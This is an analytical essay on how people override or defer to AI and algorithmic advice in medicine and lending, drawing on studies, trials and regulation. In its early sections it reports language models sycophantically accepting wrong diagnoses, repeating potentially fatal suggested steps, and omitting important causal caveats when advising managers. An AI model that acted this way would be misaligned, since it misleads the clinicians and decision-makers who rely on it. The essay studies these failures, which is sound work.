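A doctor who challenges an assistant will often have a diagnosis in mind. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied how models respond when told what the clinician thinks. They ran each of 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times in every condition, on eight models with various settings for how much they reasoned before answering (21 versions in all). The researchers wrote the clinicians' side of the conversation themselves, and no clinicians took part.

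In one condition the model received only the case. In another it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and the expert's suggested next steps. In a third, the list came from a clinician who had missed the right diagnosis, and some of the next steps could harm the patient. The model was instructed to do its own analysis each time.

The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of this gain came from copying, since the list included the right diagnosis. The misleading list lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Models also repeated harmful suggestions. Of the next steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of the 20 runs.

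The researchers then had the simulated clinician argue with the model. If the model had chosen a wrong diagnosis, the clinician argued for the right one. If it had chosen the right diagnosis, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The last two columns below are calculated with Bayes' rule for a doctor who, before the argument, is as likely to be right as the model.

| Model | Accepted the right diagnosis | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Chance the doctor is right if the model agrees | Chance the doctor is right if it refuses |
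|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% | near 0% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% | 20% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 80% | about 44% |

GPT-4o agrees with almost anything, so its agreement is very weak evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning resists wrong arguments well, so its agreement is good evidence. But it also rejected the right diagnosis almost three times out of four, so its refusal is only weak evidence that the doctor is wrong. These results apply only when either the doctor or the model is right. They also depend on how plausible the wrong diagnosis is, since nearly all models were less likely to accept implausible ones.

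Giving reasons didn't have a consistent effect. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis in 46% of cases when the clinician gave supporting reasons and in 17% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in 43% of cases with supporting reasons and in 74% with only an assertion. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, though they haven't tested this explanation.

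When clinicians gave the models misleading lists of diagnoses, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models tested. It also preserved the benefit of an expert's list. The researchers also recommend that clinicians ask a compliant model for its own list of diagnoses before sharing their own. If both commit to a list before comparing, their agreement is informative as well as their disagreement.

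### Advice from clinicians and from neighbours

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested whether a model's response to disagreement depends on who disagrees. They gave seven models 1,035 cases in stages and asked for a diagnosis. They then told the models that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a different diagnosis, which was always wrong. The models could change their answer, keep it or decline to give one.

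All seven models were less accurate when the wrong diagnosis came from clinicians than when it came from neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The two prompts differed in more than the source, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5 mini, changing only the description of who gave the advice. Its accuracy was 64.9% after clinicians' advice and 71.8% after neighbours'. In the main test, clinicians' advice led GPT-5 mini to change 116 right diagnoses to wrong ones and to withdraw another 43 without offering a replacement. When it switched to a wrong diagnosis, it adopted the suggested one 88% of the time.

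Giving clinicians more weight than neighbours can be reasonable, since on the total evidence view an expert's opinion should count for more even if it comes without reasons. The single opinion was wrong in every case, so any model that gave weight to clinicians' opinions had to lose accuracy. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy models lose by deferring to clinicians who are wrong, but not how much they gain when the clinicians are right. A further test with panels of five clinicians partly addresses this, since accuracy rose in all seven models as more panel members backed the right diagnosis.

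The result is still uncomfortable for doctors, because an assistant that knows its user is a clinician may defer most readily to the people who rely on it to catch their mistakes. But the experiment attributed the advice to third parties, and a user's own opinion might have a different effect.

### When the assistant argues back

Much less is known about how people respond when an assistant disputes their judgement. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan whether it is appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. The participant would do this by pulling a switch in one version and by pushing a man off a footbridge in the other. After answering, participants watched a recording of ChatGPT producing arguments for the opposite view, read the arguments aloud and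 answered again.

| | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The overall age difference in reversals was not significant (p = 0.08). Only 12% of the older adults had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger ones, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the difference. People who found a decision harder were more likely to reverse it. General trust in AI made no significant difference, so a trust questionnaire would not have identified the people most likely to reverse their decisions.

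These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the reversals were improvements. No comparison group answered twice without reading an argument, or read the same arguments from a person, and some people would probably have changed their minds anyway. But the experiment shows that about a third of people may reverse a considered judgement after reading one page of argument from a machine. It is unknown whether doctors or loan officers would do so on a question within their own expertise.

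In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain why displayed reasoning might make such arguments more effective. Many assistants now show a version of the text that the model generates before its answer, often as a summary under a label such as "analysing". This text resembles a person thinking, which makes the assistant look like something that could make a judgement on the user's behalf. Users who also believe that the assistant is more knowledgeable or objective than they are then have a motive to defer to it. Yet the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and trainers should actively discourage users from asking models for their reasons.

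They review earlier research but report no new experiment, and their conclusion goes too far. Huang and Zhang found that visible calculation often accompanied good corrections. Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong advice no more often than those who read short answers. As with other explanations, displayed reasoning helps users who can check it against something independent, such as a lab result.

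### What developers ask for and what models do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to express uncertainty, especially where it should affect what the user does, and not to change position merely to agree with the user. If a conversation seemed to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model was to point this out briefly and then respect the user's decision. Anthropic asks for much the same in its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Claude should be open about how confident it is, share relevant information by default and give honest opinions instead of what people want to hear. It should also point out when a course of action seems mistaken, but leave the final decision to the user.

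Measured behaviour can fall well short of these aims. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models volunteer an important reason for doubt. The six scenarios described benefits that seemed to come from adopting AI in a business, such as lower labour costs, but the data could not establish the cause. The models had to either examine the data academically or advise a manager on what to do. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another change made at the same time.

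| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Request for advice, after being asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The models could evidently identify the problem, but they rarely mentioned it when managers most needed to hear it. Nearly all the cautious advice came in one scenario, where the manager asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, where the manager wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, only one of 200 responses was cautious. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models tested, also scored all the responses, so the scores may favour Anthropic's models. Okumura scored 50 of Opus 4.7's own answers to managers without seeing its scores, and agreed with it on 45.

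A single follow-up therefore brought out an undercutting defeater that the advice had omitted. The follow-up, a request to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", was more specific than "Are you sure?". A manager has to know that causation is the weak point before making this request. Since no scenario had data good enough to justify a causal claim, the experiment can't show whether the same request would also produce unfounded doubts about sound advice.

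It is difficult to make a model hold a right position without making it stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a model's tendency to drop right answers without new information can also damage its ability to correct wrong ones when given evidence. Lee found a similar trade-off when altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers. When the model had no room to reason before answering, the share of right answers it dropped fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Telling the model beforehand to keep its answer unless it had grounds to switch did not measurably change either rate.

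## Override controls in hospitals

When a user overrides advice in a hospital's electronic record system, they go through a series of controls, most of which record data. By contrast, a doctor who argues with a chatbot and then ignores its answer usually leaves no record of the disagreement.

Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The software compares the order with a list of dangerous combinations and opens a window that warns of bleeding. The doctor can cancel the order or continue, but may have to pick a reason for continuing from a menu, such as "patient has tolerated this before". The software stores the alert, the choice and the reason, and a pharmacist or safety committee may review these records later. Designers can make overriding easier or harder at each step.

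| Control | Overriding is easier | Overriding is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A note the doctor can ignore | A window that blocks the screen |
| Default button | "Continue" | "Cancel order" |
| Reason | None, or one click | A typed explanation |
| Limit | The doctor can always continue (soft stop) | The doctor can't continue, or needs approval (hard stop) |
| Later review | Nobody reads the log | A manager compares doctors' override rates |

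Making it harder to override advice does not always make care safer. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reviews earlier research in which hard stops often led to unsafe workarounds, while prompts to justify an override reduced inappropriate prescribing. In the paper's own simulation, which involved no clinicians, a confirmation step raised acceptance of an AI's mental health assessments by 23%. Simulated psychologists made random choices with preset probabilities. One rule turned an override into an acceptance if the override's probability was below a set level, so extra steps could only raise acceptance.

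The order of work also creates a default. A medication alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so overriding it means carrying on as planned. Accepting it means cancelling the order, finding another drug and perhaps explaining the change to the patient. When software fills in a mammogram category, only overriding takes work. People who tend to leave things as they are will therefore override many medication alerts and accept many AI diagnoses, whatever they think of the advice.

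### Medication alerts

Hospitals used rule-based medication alerts long before language models, and doctors override a large share of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them, or 92%.

The most common recorded reasons were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27%). These doctors kept the drug but said they would follow advice on using it safely, so in many overrides doctors accepted part of the recommendation. If all of them did as they promised, doctors rejected the advice outright in about 37% of cases. The log doesn't show whether they kept their promises, and a doctor in a hurry may have picked whichever reason was quickest to click.

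Override rates vary widely between hospitals. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* cites rates of 49% to 96% from other research, but reports 22% to 29% for a sample of 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia. Hospitals switch on different alerts and count overrides differently, so a lower rate doesn't mean doctors have better judgement.

A high override rate doesn't show whether doctors judge alerts well. Suppose software issues 1,000 alerts, and 50 of them concern a real danger. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 950, or 95%. Another doctor who dismissed 95% at random would have the same override rate, but would heed only two or three of the 50 real warnings.

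False alerts can teach a doctor to click "Continue" without reading. If checking an alert takes 30 seconds, checking the 1,000 alerts takes more than eight hours, or ten minutes for each real danger. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this as a form of automatism, in which dismissing alerts becomes a habit and clinicians overlook the true ones. The loss can be serious, since the same paper cites research that associates decision support with up to 81% fewer medication errors among hospital inpatients.

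Doctors who stop reading alerts have a sound reason to doubt them, because they have learned that most are false. This justifies giving each new alert less weight, but not ignoring it, since a doctor who doesn't read alerts can't notice one that deserves more weight.

Hospitals can respond by removing false alerts. If the hospital in the example switched off 700 of them, one in six of the remaining 300 would be real, and the doctor would spend three minutes per real danger instead of ten. Some false alerts come from design faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medications before the pharmacists had finished their part of the task. Another mistakenly appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. An override log helps hospitals find such faults, because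 an alert that everyone dismisses is probably wrong or badly timed.

More selective alerts can keep doctors' attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts about NSAIDs (painkillers such as ibuprofen) for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so there was no sign that doctors were tiring of the alerts.

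Nearly all of these overrides concerned patients with an earlier NSAID on record. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for those patients (845 of 1,412), compared with 4% for everyone else (37 of 949). Doctors probably took past use without obvious trouble as a reason to doubt the warning. That reason is relevant but not conclusive, because a drug can cause bleeding after months of use without problems. The counts don't show which overrides were right.

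### AI Consult as a button

Traditional alerts follow fixed rules, but a language model can generate feedback on a whole consultation. Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used one since February 2024. Clinical officers, who are not physicians, see most of its patients. They have three years of training and a one-year internship, and they diagnose and prescribe on their own.

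In the first version of the AI Consult tool, clinicians clicked a button to send the patient's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and receive written feedback. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, so Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse advice they have to request. Clinicians who don't realize they have overlooked something may not request it.

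For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 responses and judged that clinicians had followed 67 of them (58%), wholly or in part. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their own notes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

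The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two percentages measure different things. Beneficial advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed a plan, while harmful advice counted if it appeared in the final notes, even if it had been there from the start. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down.

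In 62% of visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. A clinician who never changed anything would appear to follow harmful endorsements and reject helpful corrections, even though neither had misled them. The figures are therefore good evidence that clinicians ignored much useful advice, but not that they preferred bad advice.

### Green, yellow and red

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the new version. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks the notes in the background and returns one of three colours:

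- Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the clinician has to read and acknowledge before going on. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it.

Small details affected whether clinicians could use the advice. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda raised the threshold. Because of a fault, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, which could produce another red alert. The first design also had no green check mark, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming.

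From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The software also checked the other half's notes but did not display the results, so Korom and colleagues could compare how many visits in each group were "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category came back red.

At first the tool made little difference, with 35% to 40% of visits left in red in both groups. Penda then began coaching clinicians, praising those who used the tool well and telling each one their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't.

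Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. During the coaching period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the month before coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, neither statistically significant. Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also made the software faster during that first month. OpenAI funded the research, and its employees co-wrote the paper. The physicians also judged only what clinicians had written, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

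The colours carried real information about errors, as these ratings of visits by their final colour show:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Physicians still found errors in a third of the treatment plans that received a green check mark, and they found no error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. The colour didn't distinguish good choices of tests from bad ones. The physicians' ratings are uncertain, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

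Ranking clinicians by how many visits they end with a red alert still showing counts every override against them, including the correct ones, and a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by rewording the notes. The ranking probably did more good than harm at Penda, whose own reviewers found the red alerts generally of high quality. At a hospital where most alerts are false, the same ranking would push doctors to follow wrong advice.

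### The trial and the judged overrides

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested the tool in a randomised trial, without added incentives to follow its advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

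Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Reviewers again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians with the tool.

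One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant whose heart defect a specialist later confirmed. A trial of this size can't measure how often such cases occur.

The trial also included a rare attempt to judge overrides individually. A panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and 40 as neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and rejected it in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

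Agweyu and colleagues don't give separate counts in the text for justified acceptances and justified overrides, but the totals limit the possible share of overrides that were justified. Clinicians overrode the advice wholly or in part 805 times, and 284 of all their decisions were justified. If all 284 were overrides, 35% of the overrides were justified. If all 195 full acceptances were justified, only 89 overrides were, or 11%. The true figure is probably nearer to 11%, because the advice was usually good and following good advice is usually justified.

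Many of the unjustified decisions were partial overrides. The panel judged 716 decisions unjustified, but there were only 427 full acceptances and outright refusals in total, so at least 289 of the 573 partial overrides must have been unjustified. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, following half of the advice often improved on it, but the advice in that experiment was poor much more often than here.

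The panel may have misjudged some decisions, because the clinician had met the patient and may have had a reason that wasn't in the notes. Decisions judged unjustified also rarely led to a treatment failure that the trial could detect, since about 98% of patients had none. Even so, these clinicians' main problem with red alerts was underreliance, the opposite of what most laboratory experiments on AI advice would suggest. One likely cause is the default described above, because clinicians who ignored AI Consult could carry on as planned.

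### When the outcome contradicts the AI

Physicians can also find reason to doubt an AI after the decision, when a patient doesn't respond as the AI predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from such outcomes in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited physicians online and asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

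The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

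| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and they also believed a useless drug worked. Their general attitudes toward AI and their opinion of this system's reliability, which the researchers measured only in the first experiment, did not explain how often they gave the drug.

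The first experiment was harder than it sounds because physicians who followed the labels produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, but only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug. To test the labels, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label. The average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much from.

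This excuse is weaker for the useless drug. The average physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and the two groups recovered equally often. Physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for these patients.

The experiments had no group without labels and no group with labels from a human expert, so they don't show that AI labels are especially hard to unlearn. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a similar pattern in members of the public who received labels with no mention of AI. Vinas and colleagues point out that physicians who knew nothing about the disease may have had good reason to defer to the classification. In practice, doctors know more about their patients, but they may wait weeks for an outcome, and the patient may return to a different doctor.

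One doctor's experience is therefore a weak check on an AI system. A hospital could link each override in its log to the patient's outcome and compare thousands of cases. It would have to account for how patients whose doctors override the advice differ from the rest, since they may be sicker. If nobody ever overrides the AI, the log will contain no cases to compare.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. The design must also let them remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve every recommendation, so it is less demanding than Vinas and colleagues' description of the Act, which has people validating or rejecting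 AI output in high-risk fields such as healthcare.

These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Kenyan findings support the right to override, because even good alerts were sometimes unsafe. They also show that this right achieves little by itself, since clinicians at Penda could always override AI Consult and most of their overrides of red alerts were unjustified. Making users aware of overreliance is a reasonable aim, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice even after a 20-hour course. Article 14 mentions only the danger of relying too much on AI, whereas the clinicians in Nairobi more often ignored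 advice they should have followed.

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can check its recommendations. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software for health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains what developers should disclose, including the data the software uses and how its method works. The guidance doesn't oblige doctors to carry out the review. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

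Doctors often don't review the basis for an AI recommendation even when they can. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through written cases with a language model. The clinicians typically scanned its answer for one detail that confirmed their view and then moved on. They engaged more critically when a visual display set out the AI's reasoning for comparison, though the researchers did not measure whether this improved decisions. The experiments on explanations and citations support going beyond disclosure and giving doctors something they can check quickly without relying on the AI's answer.

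Neither Article 14 nor the American guidance calls for hospitals to measure how often overrides are right. A hospital could do this by having experts review a random sample of accepted and overridden recommendations, much as the Kenyan panel did with red alerts. The sample should also include cases where the software gave no warning, since a third of the Nairobi treatment plans with a green check mark contained an error.

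## Overrides in lending and investment

A hospital can ask experts to review a sample of overrides within weeks, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### From a score to a decision

A credit-scoring model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the risk of default. The lender then has to choose a cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $4,500. Lending is profitable on average if

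P(default) < profit / (profit + loss) = 500 / 5,000 = 10%

so the system recommends approving applicants whose estimated risk is below 10% and refusing the rest. Most credit scores are higher for safer applicants, which explains the names for the two kinds of override:

- A low-side override approves someone who scores below the cut-off.
- A high-side override refuses someone who scores above it.

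Lenders commonly require loan officers who override a credit score to record a reason code, such as "long-standing customer" or "income not verified". Managers can then compare override rates between branches and check how loans with each code perform. If "long-standing customers" approved despite scoring below the cut-off default as often as their scores predicted, knowing the customer was not a good reason to doubt the score.

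### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

Suppose 1,000 people apply to this lender.

| Decision | Applicants | Estimated default rate | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above cut-off, approved | 540 | 5% | 27 |
| Above cut-off, refused (high-side override) | 60 | 5% | Unknown |
| Below cut-off, approved (low-side override) | 40 | 15% | 3 |
| Below cut-off, refused | 360 | 30% | Unknown |

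The lender can evaluate the low-side overrides. The model predicted six defaults among the 40 loans and only three occurred, so the loans earned $5,000 instead of losing $10,000. The officers may have had information that the model didn't use, although a result this good would happen by luck about one time in eight even if the model's predictions were accurate.

The lender can't tell whether the 60 high-side overrides saved money. If the officers chose whom to refuse no better than at random, three of the 60 applicants would have defaulted, and the refusals cost the lender $15,000 in lost profit. If the officers spotted real problems and 12 would have defaulted, the refusals saved $30,000. The 27 defaults among approved applicants are consistent with either case, because the model may have slightly underestimated the risk of the whole group. To find out, the lender would have to approve a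 random share of the people its officers wanted to refuse, and accept the losses.

Both of the AI's error rates are hard to measure because a loan's outcome is known only if the loan is made. The lender can see that a recommendation to approve was wrong only if the officer follows it and the borrower defaults, while a wrong recommendation to refuse can be detected only if the officer overrides it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) similarly note in *Machine + Man* that earlier research on lending could rarely identify good loans that a lender had rejected.

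### What lenders do with discretion

In business lending, an override often adjusts the recommendation rather than reversing it. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, examined 37,449 ratings of 4,414 firms made at a large American bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard rated each firm's risk from 1 to 15, and a manager could change the rating before the bank decided on a loan. Managers often did so, usually towards higher risk, and sometimes moved a firm from 7 to 13.

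Algorithms trained on the bank's records reproduced the managers' ratings with over 95% accuracy, mostly from financial figures, so much of what looked like intuition followed a pattern that a model could learn. Harding and Vasconcelos deliberately left defaults out of the analysis, so the adjustments may have been good or bad. They also mention 2020 research by Carter and Hersh in which most managers at a large bank kept their beliefs after seeing an algorithm's insights. Those managers may have been stubborn, or they may have used sound judgement because they already knew their borrowers.

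Costello and colleagues ran an experiment that measured results. The 428 lenders in it were suppliers that let business customers pay later. They all used a platform whose neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. In late 2018 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the limit, with instructions to use their expertise and private information.

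After the slider arrived, these lenders' departures from the recommended limits grew by 18% more than those of the other lenders. They moved credit between customers without lending more in total. Over the next two months, their defaults fell by 13% more than the other lenders' did, and fewer of their loans went to debt collectors. The measure of default was broad, counting any payment that became up to 30 days late.

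Lenders changed the amount of credit instead of simply accepting or refusing customers, so they could usually still see whether a customer paid. Partial overrides can therefore leave a repayment record that a refusal would not.

The gain came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly listed firms or for private firms with social media accounts. This fits Lange's condition about evidence the system plausibly missed. In one note on file, a customer assured its supplier of eventual payment because the supplier had offered 45 days' credit from the start.

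When several suppliers were competing for a customer, lenders with the slider had worse payment records than the comparison group, but their future orders grew more. The model was built to predict late payment, which a supplier may reasonably accept to some extent to win business. An override that leads to more late payment can therefore still be right for the lender.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. Lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendations to some extent. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

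Other field evidence also indicates that officers add the most value when they have their own information. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that uses AI recommendations to lend to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit when decisions used more "soft" information, such as impressions of the owner, and less when the officers' interests conflicted with the company's.

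The difficulty of a case is not enough reason to prefer human judgement. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on riskier and more complex ones. A complicated application may give an underwriter more figures to weigh but no information that the algorithm lacks.

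Discretion can also affect whether people use a model at all. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect model. People chose the model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points. A larger allowance made little difference, so they seemed to want only some control. A tight limit on adjustments may therefore help a bank whose staff would otherwise ignore the model, because it gets them to use the model and limits the damage from bad overrides. Costello's lenders already paid for their model, which may be why the slider led them further from it.

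### Showing loan officers the AI's reasons or its uncertainty

The studies of lending so far provide little evidence about displays of doubt. Costello and colleagues gave lenders more freedom to act on doubts they already had, and the car-lending experiment compared people with an algorithm. Two experiments varied the information about the AI that professional loan staff saw.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had evaluators assess loan applications with an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicants, and only some saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Evaluators were most likely to correctly disagree with the algorithm when it contradicted itself. It might, for example, recommend refusing a loan while listing a long record of punctual payments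 among its main reasons. Such a contradiction is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it gives evaluators reason to doubt the recommendation but doesn't show that the applicant will repay.

In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in risky approvals. A good display of doubt should produce this pattern, but most experiments on explanations in medicine failed to find it. Lu also warns that too much disagreement made decisions worse, because the algorithm was usually right.

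The experiment varied whether evaluators saw the rationale, but the contradictions apparently arose wherever the algorithm produced them. They may simply mark the cases in which the algorithm is least reliable. If so, a bank could use software to detect and flag them instead of relying on a busy officer to notice.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a similar field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made clearly better decisions when they had both explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant to compare them with. But the two papers share two authors and a very similar design, so they support each other less than results from separate teams would.

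The other experiment, in *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), suggests a different conclusion. In it, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors approved or refused simplified versions of real applications, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI score, some saw the exact score, and the rest learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on their group.

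The 50% threshold worked best. Specialists who saw it were six percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Compared with those who saw the exact score, they were four points more accurate and decided about 7% faster. Dreyfuss and Hoong calculate that the simpler display closed 40% of the gap between specialists who saw the exact score and a perfectly rational decision-maker, which implies a gap of about ten points.

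Hiding information can help people who would otherwise misuse it. A specialist who sees a score of 55% may hesitate and refuse the loan, although approval is the better choice when both kinds of mistake cost the same. Showing only "above 50%" removes that reason to hesitate. A real lender would need a higher threshold, because a default usually costs far more than a lost customer. In the example with the 10% cut-off, the display should show whether the chance of repayment is above 90%.

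In this design, however, the specialists' own view of an application did not help to predict repayment once the score was known, so following the score was always the best policy. The result therefore shows how to reduce underreliance when staff know nothing useful beyond the score, but it does not show how to help them catch a model's mistakes.

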